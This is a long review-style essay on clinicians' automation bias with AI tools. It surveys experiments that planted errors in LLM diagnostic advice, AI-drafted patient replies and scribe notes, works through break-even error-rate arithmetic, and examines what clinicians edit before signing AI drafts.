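The physicians followed the labels when choosing whom to treat, and still believed them after seeing 60 outcomes that should have made them doubtful.

In the first experiment, physicians who followed the AI's labels would have made the labels look right. At those treatment rates, about 65% of the "high sensitivity" patients would recover, compared with 48% of the others, simply because more of them got the drug. A physician who kept a rough count of recoveries in each group would conclude that the AI had sorted the patients well. To notice the error, the physician had to compare the two groups among treated patients only, or among untreated patients only. In a real clinic,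 the "low sensitivity" patients would have missed out on a drug that worked for them.

But this can't explain the second experiment, in which about 70% of each group recovered regardless of what the physicians did. The physicians still rated the drug about 20 points higher for the patients the AI had favoured.

It is less clear how much of this is due to AI. The labels can explain the difference between the two groups, but they are not needed to explain why physicians thought the drug worked at all, since people often overrate useless treatments when most patients get better anyway. Vinas and colleagues did not include a comparison in which the labels came from a human expert or an ordinary blood test. Their earlier experiments with members of the public found much the same behaviour without explicitly describing the labels as coming from an AI. In the first of the new experiments, physicians'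 general attitudes to AI had no significant effect on how they used the labels. Any official-looking classification would probably have had a similar effect, which fits the finding by Gaube and colleagues that doctors followed the same advice whether it came from an AI or a radiologist.

Vinas and colleagues also accept that deferring to the labels may have been sensible. Doctors learn to follow established classification systems unless they have good reason not to, and nobody told these physicians that the AI was untested. Nothing they knew about the disease could have made them suspicious. This is a fair defence of their early decisions but a weaker one of their final ratings, which they gave after seeing the results.

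The AI in these experiments only attached a label to each patient, so they provide little evidence about treatment plans written in prose. In a trial of written advice, researchers gave 92 physicians five complex cases based on real patients, with decisions to make about testing and treatment. Physicians who could use GPT-4 alongside conventional resources did significantly better than those with conventional resources alone, according to NEJM Clinician. But nobody planted errors in the advice, so the trial didn't test how the physicians would respond to a plan that recommended a dangerous drug.

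### How much unaltered advice helps

Trials that leave the model's advice alone measure its net effect, including whatever mistakes the model happens to make. Their results vary a lot.

In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) ran one of the first experiments, in which 50 physicians worked through difficult diagnostic vignettes. The median score was 76% for physicians with access to GPT-4 and 74% for those without it, which was not a significant difference. The confidence interval for the difference ran from a loss of 4 points to a gain of 8, so a modest benefit remains possible, as Sánchez notes. GPT-4 on its own scored 92%.

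These physicians had access to an AI that diagnosed better than they did, but it helped them little. The trial did not test why, but they may have asked it the wrong questions or dismissed correct answers that contradicted their first impression. Clinicians can rely on AI too little as well as too much, and some measures that make them warier of wrong advice will probably also make them reject more correct advice.

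Several later studies found larger gains. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, physicians included the right diagnosis among their top three in 65% of consultations without AI and 75% with it. The adjusted gain was 12.3 percentage points, with a wide confidence interval (2.7 to 22.6). *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases* reports bigger improvements with Claude Sonnet 4.5, a newer model than GPT-4o. Its suggestions raised accuracy from 59% to 83% among senior orthopedic physicians and from 42% to 69% among less senior ones. However, the physicians diagnosed the same 40 cases twice, first without AI and then with it, so some of the improvement may come from seeing the cases again. One would also expect a model with broad knowledge to help most with rare diseases.

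In radiology, *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* found accuracy gains of only 5.0 and 2.5 points for two formats of advice, neither statistically significant.

Averaging these numbers would be a mistake because the studies used different models, tasks and scoring systems, and the benefit plausibly depends on how much information the model can supply that the doctor lacks. But the studies show that AI advice can improve decisions overall even though clinicians are bad at catching its errors.

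### Are the planted error rates too high to matter?

Critics can reasonably object that these experiments exaggerate the danger. In Qazi and colleagues' trial, half of the recommendations shown to the flawed group were for vignettes with planted errors, and half of the responses in the general practice study were faulty. No sensible hospital would use a tool that was wrong half the time. GPT-4o is also well behind current models, which make fewer mistakes.

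The objection is right about the size of the overall effect, because advice that is wrong in 2% of cases will lower average accuracy far less than advice that is wrong in 50%. But these experiments are mainly useful for estimating how often clinicians follow an error when they meet one, and a better model doesn't automatically improve that rate. Researchers can plant errors in any model's advice. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* describes a 2026 trial that planted them in three of six ChatGPT-5.1 recommendations.

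Clinicians might catch a smaller share of errors as models improve. Automation complacency is more likely when a system is reliable, and a participant who notices a blunder in one vignette has good reason to be careful with the next. Obvious mistakes may also disappear first, leaving the ones that are hard to spot. None of the experiments here varied the error rate to test this.

The real error rate is also hard to determine. It depends on the task, as GPT-4o's results on the Chinese examination show. Ashoo cites a 2026 study that found hallucination rates of 34–37% in medical assessments by GPT-5, o3-mini and GPT-3.5. The study measured whether evidence supported the models' claims. A claim can lack support and still be true, so these rates don't measure how often a current model would recommend the wrong treatment.

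### When advice helps on average

A simple calculation shows how low the error rate has to be. Suppose right advice raises a clinician's accuracy by b percentage points compared with working alone, wrong advice lowers it by c points, and a share e of the advice is wrong. The average change in accuracy is then:

(1 − e) × b − e × c

This equals b − e × (b + c), which is positive when e is less than b/(b + c), the break-even error rate. Below that rate, clinicians do better on average with the advice than without it.

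If right advice added 10 points and wrong advice subtracted 30 (invented numbers), the gains and losses would cancel out when 10/(10 + 30), or 25%, of the advice was wrong.

| Share of advice that is wrong (invented example) | Average change in accuracy |
|---|---|
| 50% | −10 points |
| 25% | 0 |
| 10% | +6 points |
| 5% | +8 points |
| 1% | +9.6 points |

In this example, an experiment with errors in half the cases would find that the AI made doctors 10 points worse, while a hospital using the same AI with a 5% error rate would find that it made them 8 points better. Both findings would be correct, so the results with planted errors don't contradict the gains from unaltered advice.

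Qazi and colleagues' trial had no group working unaided. Its gap of about 29 points on the vignettes with planted errors therefore estimates b + c, but we can't separate the benefit of right advice (b) from the harm of wrong advice (c). If right advice was worth 10 of the 29 points, the break-even error rate is 34%. If it was worth only 3, the rate is 10%. If an AI's right advice adds nothing, the rate is zero, and any errors that mislead clinicians make the AI harmful.

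The trials of unaltered advice avoid this problem because they measure the net effect directly. If clinicians do better with a model than without it, its error rate on that task must be below break-even. But the result applies only to that task and those clinicians. A senior specialist who would have got nearly every case right gains little from correct advice and can be badly misled by wrong advice, so b is small, c may be large, and the break-even rate is low. The break-even rate could be much higher for a trainee facing a rare disease.

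How much a model's errors reduce accuracy also depends on which cases it gets wrong. The loss is small if these are mainly cases the doctor would have got wrong anyway, but large if the doctor would have found them easy.

### Rare but severe errors

Some wrong decisions harm patients more than others, but the calculation so far weights them all equally. Missing a mild chest infection may mean another appointment, while mistaking a torn aorta for a heart attack may mean giving blood-thinning drugs to someone who is bleeding internally.

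Suppose an AI advises on 1,000 patients and is wrong about 20 of them (2%). With the same invented numbers as before, its right advice adds 98 correct decisions among the other 980 patients, and its wrong advice adds 6 mistakes. The net gain of 92 correct decisions would look like a great success in a trial that measured accuracy.

Suppose that each of the 98 correct decisions prevents one minor problem, and each of the 6 mistakes does 20 times as much harm as one of those problems. The AI then prevents 98 units of harm and causes 120, so patients are worse off. If a mistake caused by wrong advice is k times as harmful as a mistake that right advice prevents, the break-even rate becomes b/(b + kc). With k = 20, it falls from 25% to about 1.6%.

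An AI could still be worth using at an error rate much higher than 25% if it catches torn aortas that doctors would have missed and errs mostly on trivial matters. So we need to know how severe the mistakes it makes and the mistakes it prevents are, which an average accuracy score doesn't measure. If clinicians are no better at catching AI errors when the stakes are high, as the npj Digital Medicine study suggests, we can't count on them to filter out the worst ones.

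Such errors are also unlikely to come up in ordinary trials. The 44 physicians in Pakistan worked through at most 264 cases between them, so an error that occurs naturally once in 1,000 cases would probably not have appeared. Planting errors is artificial, but it may be the only practical way to find out how doctors respond to a rare and dangerous mistake before patients are exposed to it.

### The limits of vignettes

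Most of this evidence comes from written cases, which differ from clinical work in ways that could make overreliance look better or worse than it is.

A vignette gives the doctor the relevant facts in a few paragraphs, which rules out two things that can happen with a real patient. When the doctor has to find the facts, wrong advice early on could influence which questions they ask and which tests they order, and they might never come across the finding that would have exposed the error. But new evidence, such as a normal scan or something the patient says, can also contradict the AI's suggestion.

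A vignette also ends when the doctor submits an answer. In a hospital, a wrong first diagnosis may last only until the blood results come back or a colleague takes over. A 14-point drop in a diagnostic score therefore doesn't mean that 14 more patients in every 100 would be harmed. Treatment decisions can be harder to reverse, but the experiments that planted errors in language models' advice have concentrated on diagnosis.

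The physicians in Pakistan had recently learned how to evaluate AI output critically, had an average of more than 12 minutes for each case, and had no patients waiting. These conditions should have made them more careful than usual, so they might catch fewer errors in a busy clinic. But some may have made less effort to check than they would have for a real patient.

Researchers also tend to choose difficult cases, because everyone gets the easy ones right, which leaves no effect to measure. Many decisions in everyday practice are routine, and neither right nor wrong advice would change them much. The effect per case is therefore probably smaller than in the trials, although a doctor may see more patients in a day than a trial participant sees in the whole experiment.

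Simulated consultations avoid some of these problems because the doctor has to gather the information as well as interpret it. Researchers could plant errors in the AI's advice during these consultations and include a group of doctors working unaided for comparison. This would show whether talking to the patient helps doctors catch wrong advice or whether the advice shapes the conversation first.

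## Experiments: errors planted in drafted messages and notes

A doctor reviewing an AI draft is usually trying to finish a task, such as clearing the day's messages, and has to notice an error without having asked a question, unlike a doctor who asks an AI for a diagnosis. The best-known experiment on how well doctors notice such errors included only 20 doctors and four errors.

### A simulated inbox with four errors

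Biro and colleagues published the experiment in npj Digital Medicine in 2025. They gave primary care physicians 18 patient messages, each with an AI-drafted reply, and asked them to review and edit the drafts before "sending" them. Four of the drafts contained planted errors. The physicians worked at 13 sites of one hospital system in the Baltimore-Washington area, according to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses to Patient Portal*.

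| Seeded error | How it could harm a patient |
|---|---|
| A typo in the name of a medicine | Some drug names differ by only a few letters, so the patient could look up or ask for the wrong drug |
| Outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination | The patient could miss a recommended dose |
| A reply that didn't convey the urgency of a possible blood clot | A clot can travel to the lungs and kill, so waiting for an appointment is dangerous |
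| A reply that treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis as a stomach bug | The child could die without emergency treatment |

In diabetic ketoacidosis, the body has too little insulin and breaks down fat instead of sugar, which makes the blood acidic. It often causes vomiting and stomach pain, so a stomach virus is a natural first guess, and the dangerous draft is therefore plausible.

On average, the physicians missed about two thirds of the erroneous drafts. At least 13 of the 20 missed each error, and only one physician corrected all four. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* reports that five flagged the ketoacidosis error. The other 15 would have sent the family generic advice about stomach viruses when the child needed to be in hospital.

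Between 35% and 45% of the physicians sent each erroneous draft without edits. Since at least 65% missed each error, at least 20% must have edited the draft and still left the error in. Editing a draft therefore doesn't necessarily mean the physician checked it for errors, which is a problem for studies of deployed tools that can only count edits.

Afterwards, 90% of the physicians agreed that the drafts were trustworthy, 95% that they were helpful, 75% that they were safe to use and 70% that they were accurate. The physicians were rating the whole set, and 14 of the 18 drafts had no seeded error, which makes the high ratings more reasonable. But the ratings still suggest that most of the physicians did not realize how much they had missed.

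### How much of this is automation bias?

In *Research Explores the Value of Rapid Testing of AI in Healthcare*, Biro and Ratwani offer several explanations, including automation complacency and a tendency to be less critical of drafts that match one's expectations. Both are plausible, but the experiment didn't test them.

It also had no group of physicians who wrote their replies from scratch. Some doctors might have missed the ketoacidosis without any draft, and a doctor who hadn't kept up with vaccination guidance would have given outdated advice anyway. Of the four errors, only the typo almost certainly came from the draft. The two-thirds figure measures how often errors get past a reviewing doctor, and only an unknown part of it is due to the AI.

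The numbers are also too small to compare the four errors, or to conclude that doctors are worse at spotting ketoacidosis than typos. If seven of 20 doctors catch an error, the true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 18% to 57%. If five of 20 catch it, the rate could be anywhere from 11% to 47%.

Even so, if doctors reliably caught errors like these, it would be very unlikely for 13 or more of 20 to miss every one of them. The physicians had only 18 messages, while primary care physicians get almost 50 a day, according to Biro and Ratwani. A doctor who knew the child, though, might have thought of diabetes sooner.

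### How far drafts shape the reply

In an earlier study, *The impact of using a large language model to respond to patient messages*, Chen and colleagues (2024) looked at what doctors keep from a draft, whether or not it is wrong. They had GPT-4 invent 100 scenarios about patients with cancer, each with a question from the patient. Six radiation oncologists wrote replies themselves, then edited replies drafted by GPT-4 without knowing whether a person or a machine had written them. In 31% of cases, the oncologists thought a human had written GPT-4's draft.

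Mass General Brigham, the hospital group behind the study, reported that the edited replies were closer in length and content to GPT-4's drafts than to the replies the oncologists had written themselves.

This may be anchoring, or the oncologists may simply have liked what they read. GPT-4 gave patients more background information than the doctors did, and the doctors often kept it. More worryingly, GPT-4 gave fewer direct instructions. A doctor writing from scratch might tell a patient to go to hospital tonight, but might not think to add this to a long, friendly draft that seems finished.

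The oncologists judged that 7.1% of the drafts could put the patient at risk if sent unedited, and that 0.6% could put the patient at risk of death. The usual reason was that the draft didn't tell the patient to get medical care urgently. Two of the errors that Biro and colleagues planted were of this kind, so those two were realistic. But Chen and colleagues planted no errors, and the similarity between drafts and edited replies doesn't measure how many mistakes the oncologists let through.

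Later studies give a more favourable picture of what doctors do with drafts. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) covers 23 studies. In one, retinal specialists rated answers to 21 questions about eye conditions, and the answers that combined an expert's work with GPT-4's were rated highest for overall quality. Keeping some of the AI's content can evidently improve a reply.

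In another study in the review, by Tai-Seale and colleagues, physicians answering real messages wrote significantly longer replies when they had access to AI drafts, which fits Chen's finding. But examples showed that physicians kept the pleasantries and changed the substance. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* likewise found that clinicians in live pilots used few of the drafts and had to edit nearly all of those they used.

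That is very different from the simulation, where over a third of the physicians sent each erroneous draft unedited. Perhaps doctors are more careful with real patients, or the drafts in the pilots needed more obvious repairs. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) describes a study of 146,000 conversations between patients and primary care physicians, and emphasizes the time doctors lose to AI errors. But doctors lose time mostly to the errors they notice, so lost time is a poor guide to the ones they miss.

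### Visit notes and summaries

The evidence on visit notes, chart summaries and discharge summaries is less direct. The most relevant studies either had clinicians review AI summaries that contained the model's own mistakes or planted errors in reports that people had written.

Bedi, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, took the first approach. Three clinicians, all co-authors, each reviewed 25 AI summaries of consultations or hospital stays. In about half of the reviews, software flagged likely errors. In the other 38, the clinicians had only the summary and the full source. They highlighted important source sentences missing from the summary, then edited the summary.

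Without the software, the three found an average of 50.4% of the missing content, with individual rates of 70%, 63% and 20%. They removed or rewrote 47% of the hallucinated sentences.

These clinicians had the source beside them, instructions to look for gaps and an average of more than 11 minutes per summary. Doctors signing notes rarely have all three, so they would probably do worse.

But the figures depend on GPT-5's labels for missing and hallucinated sentences, and the clinicians often disagreed with those labels. Of the roughly 33 sentences they highlighted per review, GPT-5 labeled only 15% as missing content. The hallucination figure is also hard to interpret because one clinician reported rewriting most of the summaries from scratch, which would remove many false sentences whether or not the clinician had noticed that they were false.

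Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Error Detection in Emergency Radiology Reports Using a Large Language Model*, did plant errors, and they recorded which types people caught. They took 100 emergency radiology reports from a Chinese hospital and put a total of 64 errors into 50 of them. Twelve radiologists then checked all 100. Pooling the counts for the four radiologists at each level gives these detection rates:

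| Type of error | Senior radiologists | Attending radiologists | Residents | All 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing words or findings | 75% | 67% | 44% | 62% |
| Wrong words inserted | 88% | 59% | 41% | 63% |
| Wrong side or position, such as left for right | 88% | 75% | 57% | 73% |
| Spelling | 77% | 64% | 54% | 65% |
| Other, such as dates and units | 77% | 65% | 23% | 55% |

Experience mattered much more than the type of error. Each radiologist raised false alarms on only 2–8% of the reports, so they weren't just flagging everything.

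These rates are about twice those in the simulated inbox, but the radiologists had an easier task because they knew their job was to find errors, while the primary care physicians were answering messages. The reports were also short and written by people, so the radiologists did not have to decide whether to trust an AI draft.

*MEDEC* (2024) is a set of clinical notes for testing error detection, in which the only errors are false content. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) reports that two physicians judged whether notes in one part of the set contained an error and were right 81% and 69% of the time. These figures also count the error-free notes that the physicians judged correctly, so they are not the share of errors caught.

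Checking can work well for some kinds of text. O´Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues (2026), in *For the record*, cite a study in which human review of notes produced by speech recognition cut clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%. But speech recognition errors are often words that make no sense, and a language model's errors are rarely so easy to spot.

### Is missing content harder to catch than false content?

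O'Kane and colleagues suggest that omissions are harder to detect than added or altered content, and AI checkers certainly detect them less reliably. Fox and colleagues built 500 pairs of visit notes that were identical except for one planted error, and asked language models to score them against the transcript. Across eight checker setups, the flawed note scored lower in 79–94% of pairs when the error was added or altered content, but in only 50–63% when content was missing. Guessing would give 50%.

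The results for people look different:

| Study | Text | False content caught | Missing content caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biro and colleagues | AI replies to patients | About a quarter to a third | About a quarter to a third |
| Bedi and colleagues | AI summaries | 47% | 50% |
| Shen and colleagues | Radiologists' reports | 63% (wrong words inserted) | 62% |

None of the three studies shows a clear gap. The first row follows Fox and colleagues' interpretation of the study and is based on only four errors, and the second is based on only three reviewers. A large difference would probably still have appeared in at least one of the three studies.

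A likely explanation is that the participants had the missing material in front of them. The child's symptoms were in the message the physicians were answering, and the clinicians in Bedi's study had the full source. Many gaps in the radiology reports were visible from the report itself, for example when the findings included a swollen sinus but the conclusion was that the scan was normal.

A doctor who reads a chart summary instead of the chart has no such help, so the lack of a gap in these studies is not very reassuring about chart summaries.

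*Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* collected 147 sets of comments from 10 physicians on AI chart summaries. The physicians reported missing or confusing information more often than hallucinations, but they could only report the gaps they knew about.

An experiment that removes facts from notes would be hard to build because notes often repeat facts. Fox and colleagues found that 32% of the facts they considered removing appeared in more than one place. Of their 126 attempts to remove every trace of a fact, 44% failed their checks, mostly because the fact was still there in some form or the note no longer read naturally.

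Information missing from only part of a note may deserve more attention than information missing from all of it. For example, the examination section may no longer record a finding that the assessment still refers to. The note seems complete, but a colleague can't tell from it what the doctor found. Fox and colleagues know of no published figure for how often people catch such gaps.

### From planted errors to real ones

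Biro and colleagues planted errors in 22% of their drafts, so their experiment shows whether doctors catch such errors but not how often they occur.

Combining the studies doesn't give a reliable estimate of how many replies would go out with a risky error. The figure would be nearly 5%, if 7.1% of drafts are risky and doctors miss two thirds of the errors. The 7.1% comes from GPT-4's answers to cancer questions that GPT-4 had invented, and the two thirds comes from a test of four errors that researchers had picked. Current models also make fewer mistakes than GPT-4.

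Another limitation of the studies of notes and summaries is that most of the reviewers had never met the patient, which probably makes them worse at catching some errors. Fox and colleagues mention that two of three commercial scribes they tested wrote up physical examinations in notes of telephone consultations. The doctor who made the call would know that no examination took place, but an outside reviewer with only the note might see nothing wrong.

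Memory may be less useful for spotting what a note leaves out. A doctor who remembers that the patient stopped taking a tablet doesn't need to read it in the note, and might not notice the omission.

Biro and Ratwani describe a simulation that comes closer to a real visit. Two physicians and two researchers playing patients read out 11 scripted consultations while two AI scribes listened, which produced 44 draft notes. The physicians then edited the notes, spending almost four and a half minutes on each. The team found 127 errors in 31 of the notes, and missing content was the most common type. Nobody had planted these errors, so the count excludes any that everyone overlooked. If researchers planted a few errors, the same set-up could measure what doctors miss in notes of conversations they have just had.

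Clinicians in these experiments may also have seen some of the errors counted as missed and chosen to leave them. In *RadMatch* (2026), researchers planted errors in radiology reports and intended all of them to be clinically significant, but the radiologists who reviewed the reports graded 71% of the hallucinations as insignificant. Some of the physicians in the simulated inbox may have seen the misspelled medicine and decided that the patient would understand. It is much less plausible that 15 of them recognized diabetic ketoacidosis and left in the advice about stomach viruses.

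## Records from deployed tools: what clinicians change before they sign

Health systems that use ambient scribes can keep both the AI draft and the note the doctor signed, so researchers can compare the two. A pilot at UC Davis Health is especially useful because the doctors also rated some drafts for errors.

### Errors and edits at UC Davis

In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026), 31 physicians used an AI scribe to draft 7,545 notes in July and August 2024. All were volunteers, and about three quarters worked in family or internal medicine. The researchers asked each physician to rate 20 drafts from their own visits, but most rated fewer, for a total of 356. The physicians scored the severity of each error from 0 to 5, based on the harm it could do if uncorrected.

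| Problem in the draft | Share of rated drafts | Share with severity 4 or 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Missing content | 18.0% | 2.0% |
| Hallucination | 11.5% | 2.5% |
| Something said in the visit but recorded wrongly | 9.3% | 1.4% |
| Biased wording | 1.1% | 0.6% |

Nineteen drafts (5.3%) contained an error that risked serious harm. One told a patient with ankle pain to start aspirin, which was not the plan. Another wrongly stated that the patient had diabetes, and a third left out the patient's reports of weight loss and fatigue. The physicians found nothing wrong with 68% of the drafts.

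With only 356 drafts, sampling error alone means the true rate of serious errors could be anywhere from about 3% to 8%. The 5.3% figure may also be too low, because physicians could report only the errors they noticed.

The scribe's vendor supplied editing figures for only 960 notes. In the median note, physicians changed 9% of the words, and they left 143 notes (14.9%) unedited. Editing varied widely among physicians, with one changing an average of 1.9% of the words and another 69.3%.

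Physicians may have checked the 14.9% of notes they left unedited and found nothing to change. They found no problem in 68% of the drafts they rated, so all 143 unedited notes could have been correct. The two percentages also imply that physicians edited many drafts in which they saw no error.

The percentage of words changed is no better a measure of checking, because it counts all words equally. Changing "continue metformin" to "stop metformin" alters one word, while rewriting the family history in a preferred style may alter 50. The ratings and the editing figures also come from different sets of notes, so they can't show whether the physicians corrected the 19 serious errors.

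### Errors per note and errors per sentence

*A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, 2025) reports much lower error rates. Of the 12,999 sentences in the notes, 1.47% contained hallucinations. Of the 49,590 sentences in the consultation transcripts, 3.45% had content missing from the notes.

The team had GPT-4 write 450 notes, mainly from mock consultations in primary care. Two doctors compared each note with its transcript sentence by sentence, and a senior clinician settled disagreements. They called an error major if it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment.

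Error rates per sentence look reassuring partly because a note has many sentences. The same counts work out to about one major hallucination for every five notes and nearly two major omissions for every three. Hallucinations were more often major (44%, against 17% of omissions), but omissions were so much more common that they accounted for most of the major errors.

These averages include prompts that the team tried and rejected. One rejected prompt produced 25 major hallucinations in 25 notes. Of the two best prompts, one produced one major hallucination and ten major omissions in 25 notes, and the other produced two major hallucinations and no major omissions. All of the researchers worked for Tortus AI, which develops such tools, and GPT-4 is now an old model, so the figures are a poor guide to any scribe on sale today.

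Asgari and colleagues found an average of almost four missing items per note, whereas the UC Davis physicians reported missing content in fewer than one draft in five. The tools and definitions differed, but some of the gap probably arises because people who check a note line by line against a transcript find omissions that a doctor working from memory does not.

### What clinicians edit, and why

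Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026) at the University of California, Irvine, have looked most closely at what clinicians change. In *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?*, they identified 713 edits in 200 notes by 73 clinicians in 33 specialties. Tests, procedures and lab orders came up in 40.0% of the edits, symptoms in 30.3%, medicines in 27.3% and diagnoses in 25.9%, and an edit could fall into several categories. Changes of terminology and tone were much less common.

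Some edits clearly corrected mistakes. One draft had a patient taking "one pump" of the epilepsy drug Keppra twice a day, and the clinician changed this to 500 mg. Other edits made a correct statement more precise, such as changing "epilepsy" to "refractory focal epilepsy". Clinicians also softened claims, for example by changing "due to" to "likely due to". A larger comparison, *Examine Clinicians' Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation* (2026), also found that clinicians added hedges more often than they removed them.

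This is good evidence that many clinicians engage with the substance of a draft. It can't show how reliably they do so, because Guo and colleagues sampled only notes that clinicians had edited. They also had no recordings and did not check whether the drafts or final notes were right, so they could not tell whether a clinician who fixed the dose of one drug had overlooked the wrong dose of another.

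Clinicians also edit drafts for reasons other than accuracy. Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026) interviewed 30 clinicians at the same institution for *Clinicians' rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes*.

| Reason for editing | Clinicians who mentioned it (of 30) |
|---|---|
| Making the note more professional and quicker to review | 26 |
| Adding detail their specialty needs | 25 |
| Meeting billing, legal and evidence standards | 25 |
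| Correcting factual, transcription and attribution errors | 17 |

The errors they described could be serious. One draft recorded a spouse's transplant as the patient's own. But a clinician can shorten a note and add the details an insurer requires without checking its facts. *Actionable Feedback* (2026) tries to address this by grouping all changes made for the same reason into one edit. This is more informative than counting words, provided that researchers can infer the reason correctly.

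Editing also depends on the tool and the setting. *Consumer-to-Clinical Language Shifts in Ambient AI Draft Notes and Clinician-Finalized Documentation* (Cho, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compared 71,173 draft sections from Irvine with the final versions. The final text contained 28% fewer everyday terms for medical matters and 29% fewer clinical ones, so clinicians were mostly cutting. Of the 207 clinicians with enough sections to analyse, 175 edited moderately, 28 made very large changes, and four made no change that the study measured in any section.

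Doctors in a Melbourne emergency department mostly added text to the notes an AI scribe drafted. *Evaluation of an AI Scribe Tool in the Emergency Department* (Akhlaghi, Freeman and colleagues, 2026) covers 248 patient visits over four weeks in 2025. The scribe wrote about 44,600 words, and the doctors added 18,140 and deleted 2,274. These counts are approximate, since they imply longer final notes than the paper reports. *Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine* describes an American study of 710 emergency visits in which physicians also added more text with an AI scribe than with a human one.

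The Melbourne team also checked whether the material doctors added was already in the transcript, which included anything the doctor had dictated. For 722 of the 872 additions (83%), it was, so doctors were restoring information the scribe had left out. This is the clearest evidence from a deployed tool that doctors catch missing content. It does not show how much they missed, because the researchers traced only doctors' additions and did not search the transcripts for facts that never reached the final note.

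Deletions were rare, and the median note had none. The scribe may seldom have written anything false, or doctors may be better at noticing that something they said is missing than at noticing a plausible sentence that shouldn't be there.

Some false content is easy to notice. *Transforming Cardiology with AI*, a report from a clinic working in Dutch, describes an AI scribe that turned the stomach drug pantoprazole into the Dutch word for plant care, and the heart drug nebivolol into a statement that the patient "reports no fun". The clinic also caught a draft that advised a heart patient to continue chemotherapy, after the patient had talked about a past cancer. That error is much more dangerous because it reads like something a doctor might write.

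### The notes with no recorded edits

The largest of these studies, *Evaluation of an AI Medical Scribe After 236,153 Notes*, excluded the notes that matter most here, those with no recorded edits. Sanmark, Vartiainen and colleagues (2026) collected 376,596 notes from Capio Ramsay Santé, a large health care provider in Sweden, between April 2024 and October 2025. They removed 2,247 that had apparently been open for more than three hours and 138,196 that had no recorded edits, leaving 236,153.

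An unedited note could have had any of three histories:

- The clinician accepted the draft as it was and transferred it to the patient's record.
- The clinician transferred it first and then edited it in the record system, where the scribe couldn't log the changes.
- The clinician abandoned it and wrote the note from scratch.

The study excluded notes with no recorded editing time. In these cases, the clinician may have accepted the draft unchanged, edited it without the edits being recorded, or abandoned it. Even an unchanged draft could reflect either an excellent draft or a careless doctor. The researchers wanted to measure how long editing takes, so the exclusion was reasonable, because counting all these notes as zero seconds of work would have made the scribe look better than it was. But without them, the study can't show how many drafts entered the record unchanged. The vendor's system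 logs which notes clinicians transfer, but the researchers did not receive that information for individual notes. They say future work could link it, which would at least separate the abandoned drafts from the rest.

Among the edited notes, the median editing time was 93 seconds, measured from the first change to the last, including any pauses. A doctor who reads for two minutes and then corrects one word would therefore register almost no editing time, and a phone call between two changes would count as editing.

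The Swedish study also compared each clinician's first two months with later use, which bears directly on automation complacency. If clinicians checked less as they got used to the scribe, one would expect shorter editing times and more unedited notes. Neither happened. The median editing time was 84.0 seconds in the first two months and 84.5 seconds afterwards, and the share of notes without edits went from 42.4% to 41.2%. (These shares are higher than the 37% implied by the study's overall totals, and the paper doesn't explain the difference.)

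This is mildly reassuring. But clinicians had about five hours of training, and the software makes them wait through a review period before they can transfer a note, so habits might slip more in a system without these safeguards. Steady editing also doesn't show that doctors are still reading carefully, since they can keep trimming and rephrasing drafts out of habit while paying less attention to the facts. Several authors have ties to the vendor or the health care provider, although the statistician who did the analysis had none to the vendor.

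### What clinicians say about checking

Surveys can cover the reading that edit logs miss, but they depend on clinicians' memory and candour. In Blease and colleagues' survey of British GPs, 44% of the 141 scribe users found errors in 10–30% of their notes. While 41% said they correct nearly all their notes, 16% said they correct 10% or fewer.

The 16% may include some doctors who don't check carefully. It may also include doctors with straightforward patients, since GPs reported more errors when several people were in the room, when the patient's history was complicated and when the patient's first language wasn't English. Most users saw more than 25 patients a day, which leaves little time for checking. Half considered the errors insignificant or minor, and 14% considered them significant to critical.

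Hospital staff on Australia's Gold Coast reported similar problems after a 16-week trial of an AI scribe in 2024. Memon, Brand and colleagues (2026), in *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology*, received survey answers from 43 of the 100 clinicians who had licences to use it. Of those 43, 47% had seen hallucinations, including invented drug allergies, blood pressure readings and smoking status. The wording of drafts and final notes overlapped by 58% on average across 21 pairs. A summary of the trial describes this as clinicians accepting 58% of the scribe's output without modification, but the figure doesn't measure how many notes doctors signed unread or unchanged.

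In interviews, one medical officer worried that people would stop checking once they got used to the scribe, adding, "I know that busy doctors don't check things". Another was surprised by a passage in a draft and couldn't remember whether the conversation had happened. This doctor ended up trusting the scribe, and pointed out that double-checking could take as long as writing the note. A doctor's memory of the visit is supposed to be the main protection against errors in a scribe's draft, but it can evidently fail.

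### How to find out whether doctors read the drafts

Edit rates can't answer this question, but two other kinds of data would help.

One measure of review is the logged time between opening a draft and signing it. To estimate how much time their scribe saved, Akhlaghi and colleagues assumed that doctors read drafts at 238 words a minute, a typical speed for adults. At that speed, the median Melbourne draft of 168 words takes about 42 seconds, but nobody observed whether the doctors spent that long. If a doctor signed such a note four seconds after opening it, one could be fairly sure that the doctor had not read it all. A longer interval doesn't prove that the doctor read the note carefully, because a draft can sit open while the doctor talks to a nurse.

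The second is an audit that compares signed notes with recordings of the visits. It directly measures how many of the draft's errors remain after the doctor signs, which is what matters for patients. None of the studies of edits described here did this. The Melbourne team had the transcript, draft and final note for every visit, so a reviewer could have listed the errors in each draft and counted how many remained in the final note.

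Such audits require clinicians to spend hours comparing documents and health systems to keep recordings of private conversations. The Swedish scribe doesn't store audio, which is good for patients' privacy but makes it impossible to check a signed note against the recording later. A transcript is a partial substitute, but if the software misheard the name of a drug, the transcript will contain the same mistake as the note.

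### A trial that found no shift in doctors' notes

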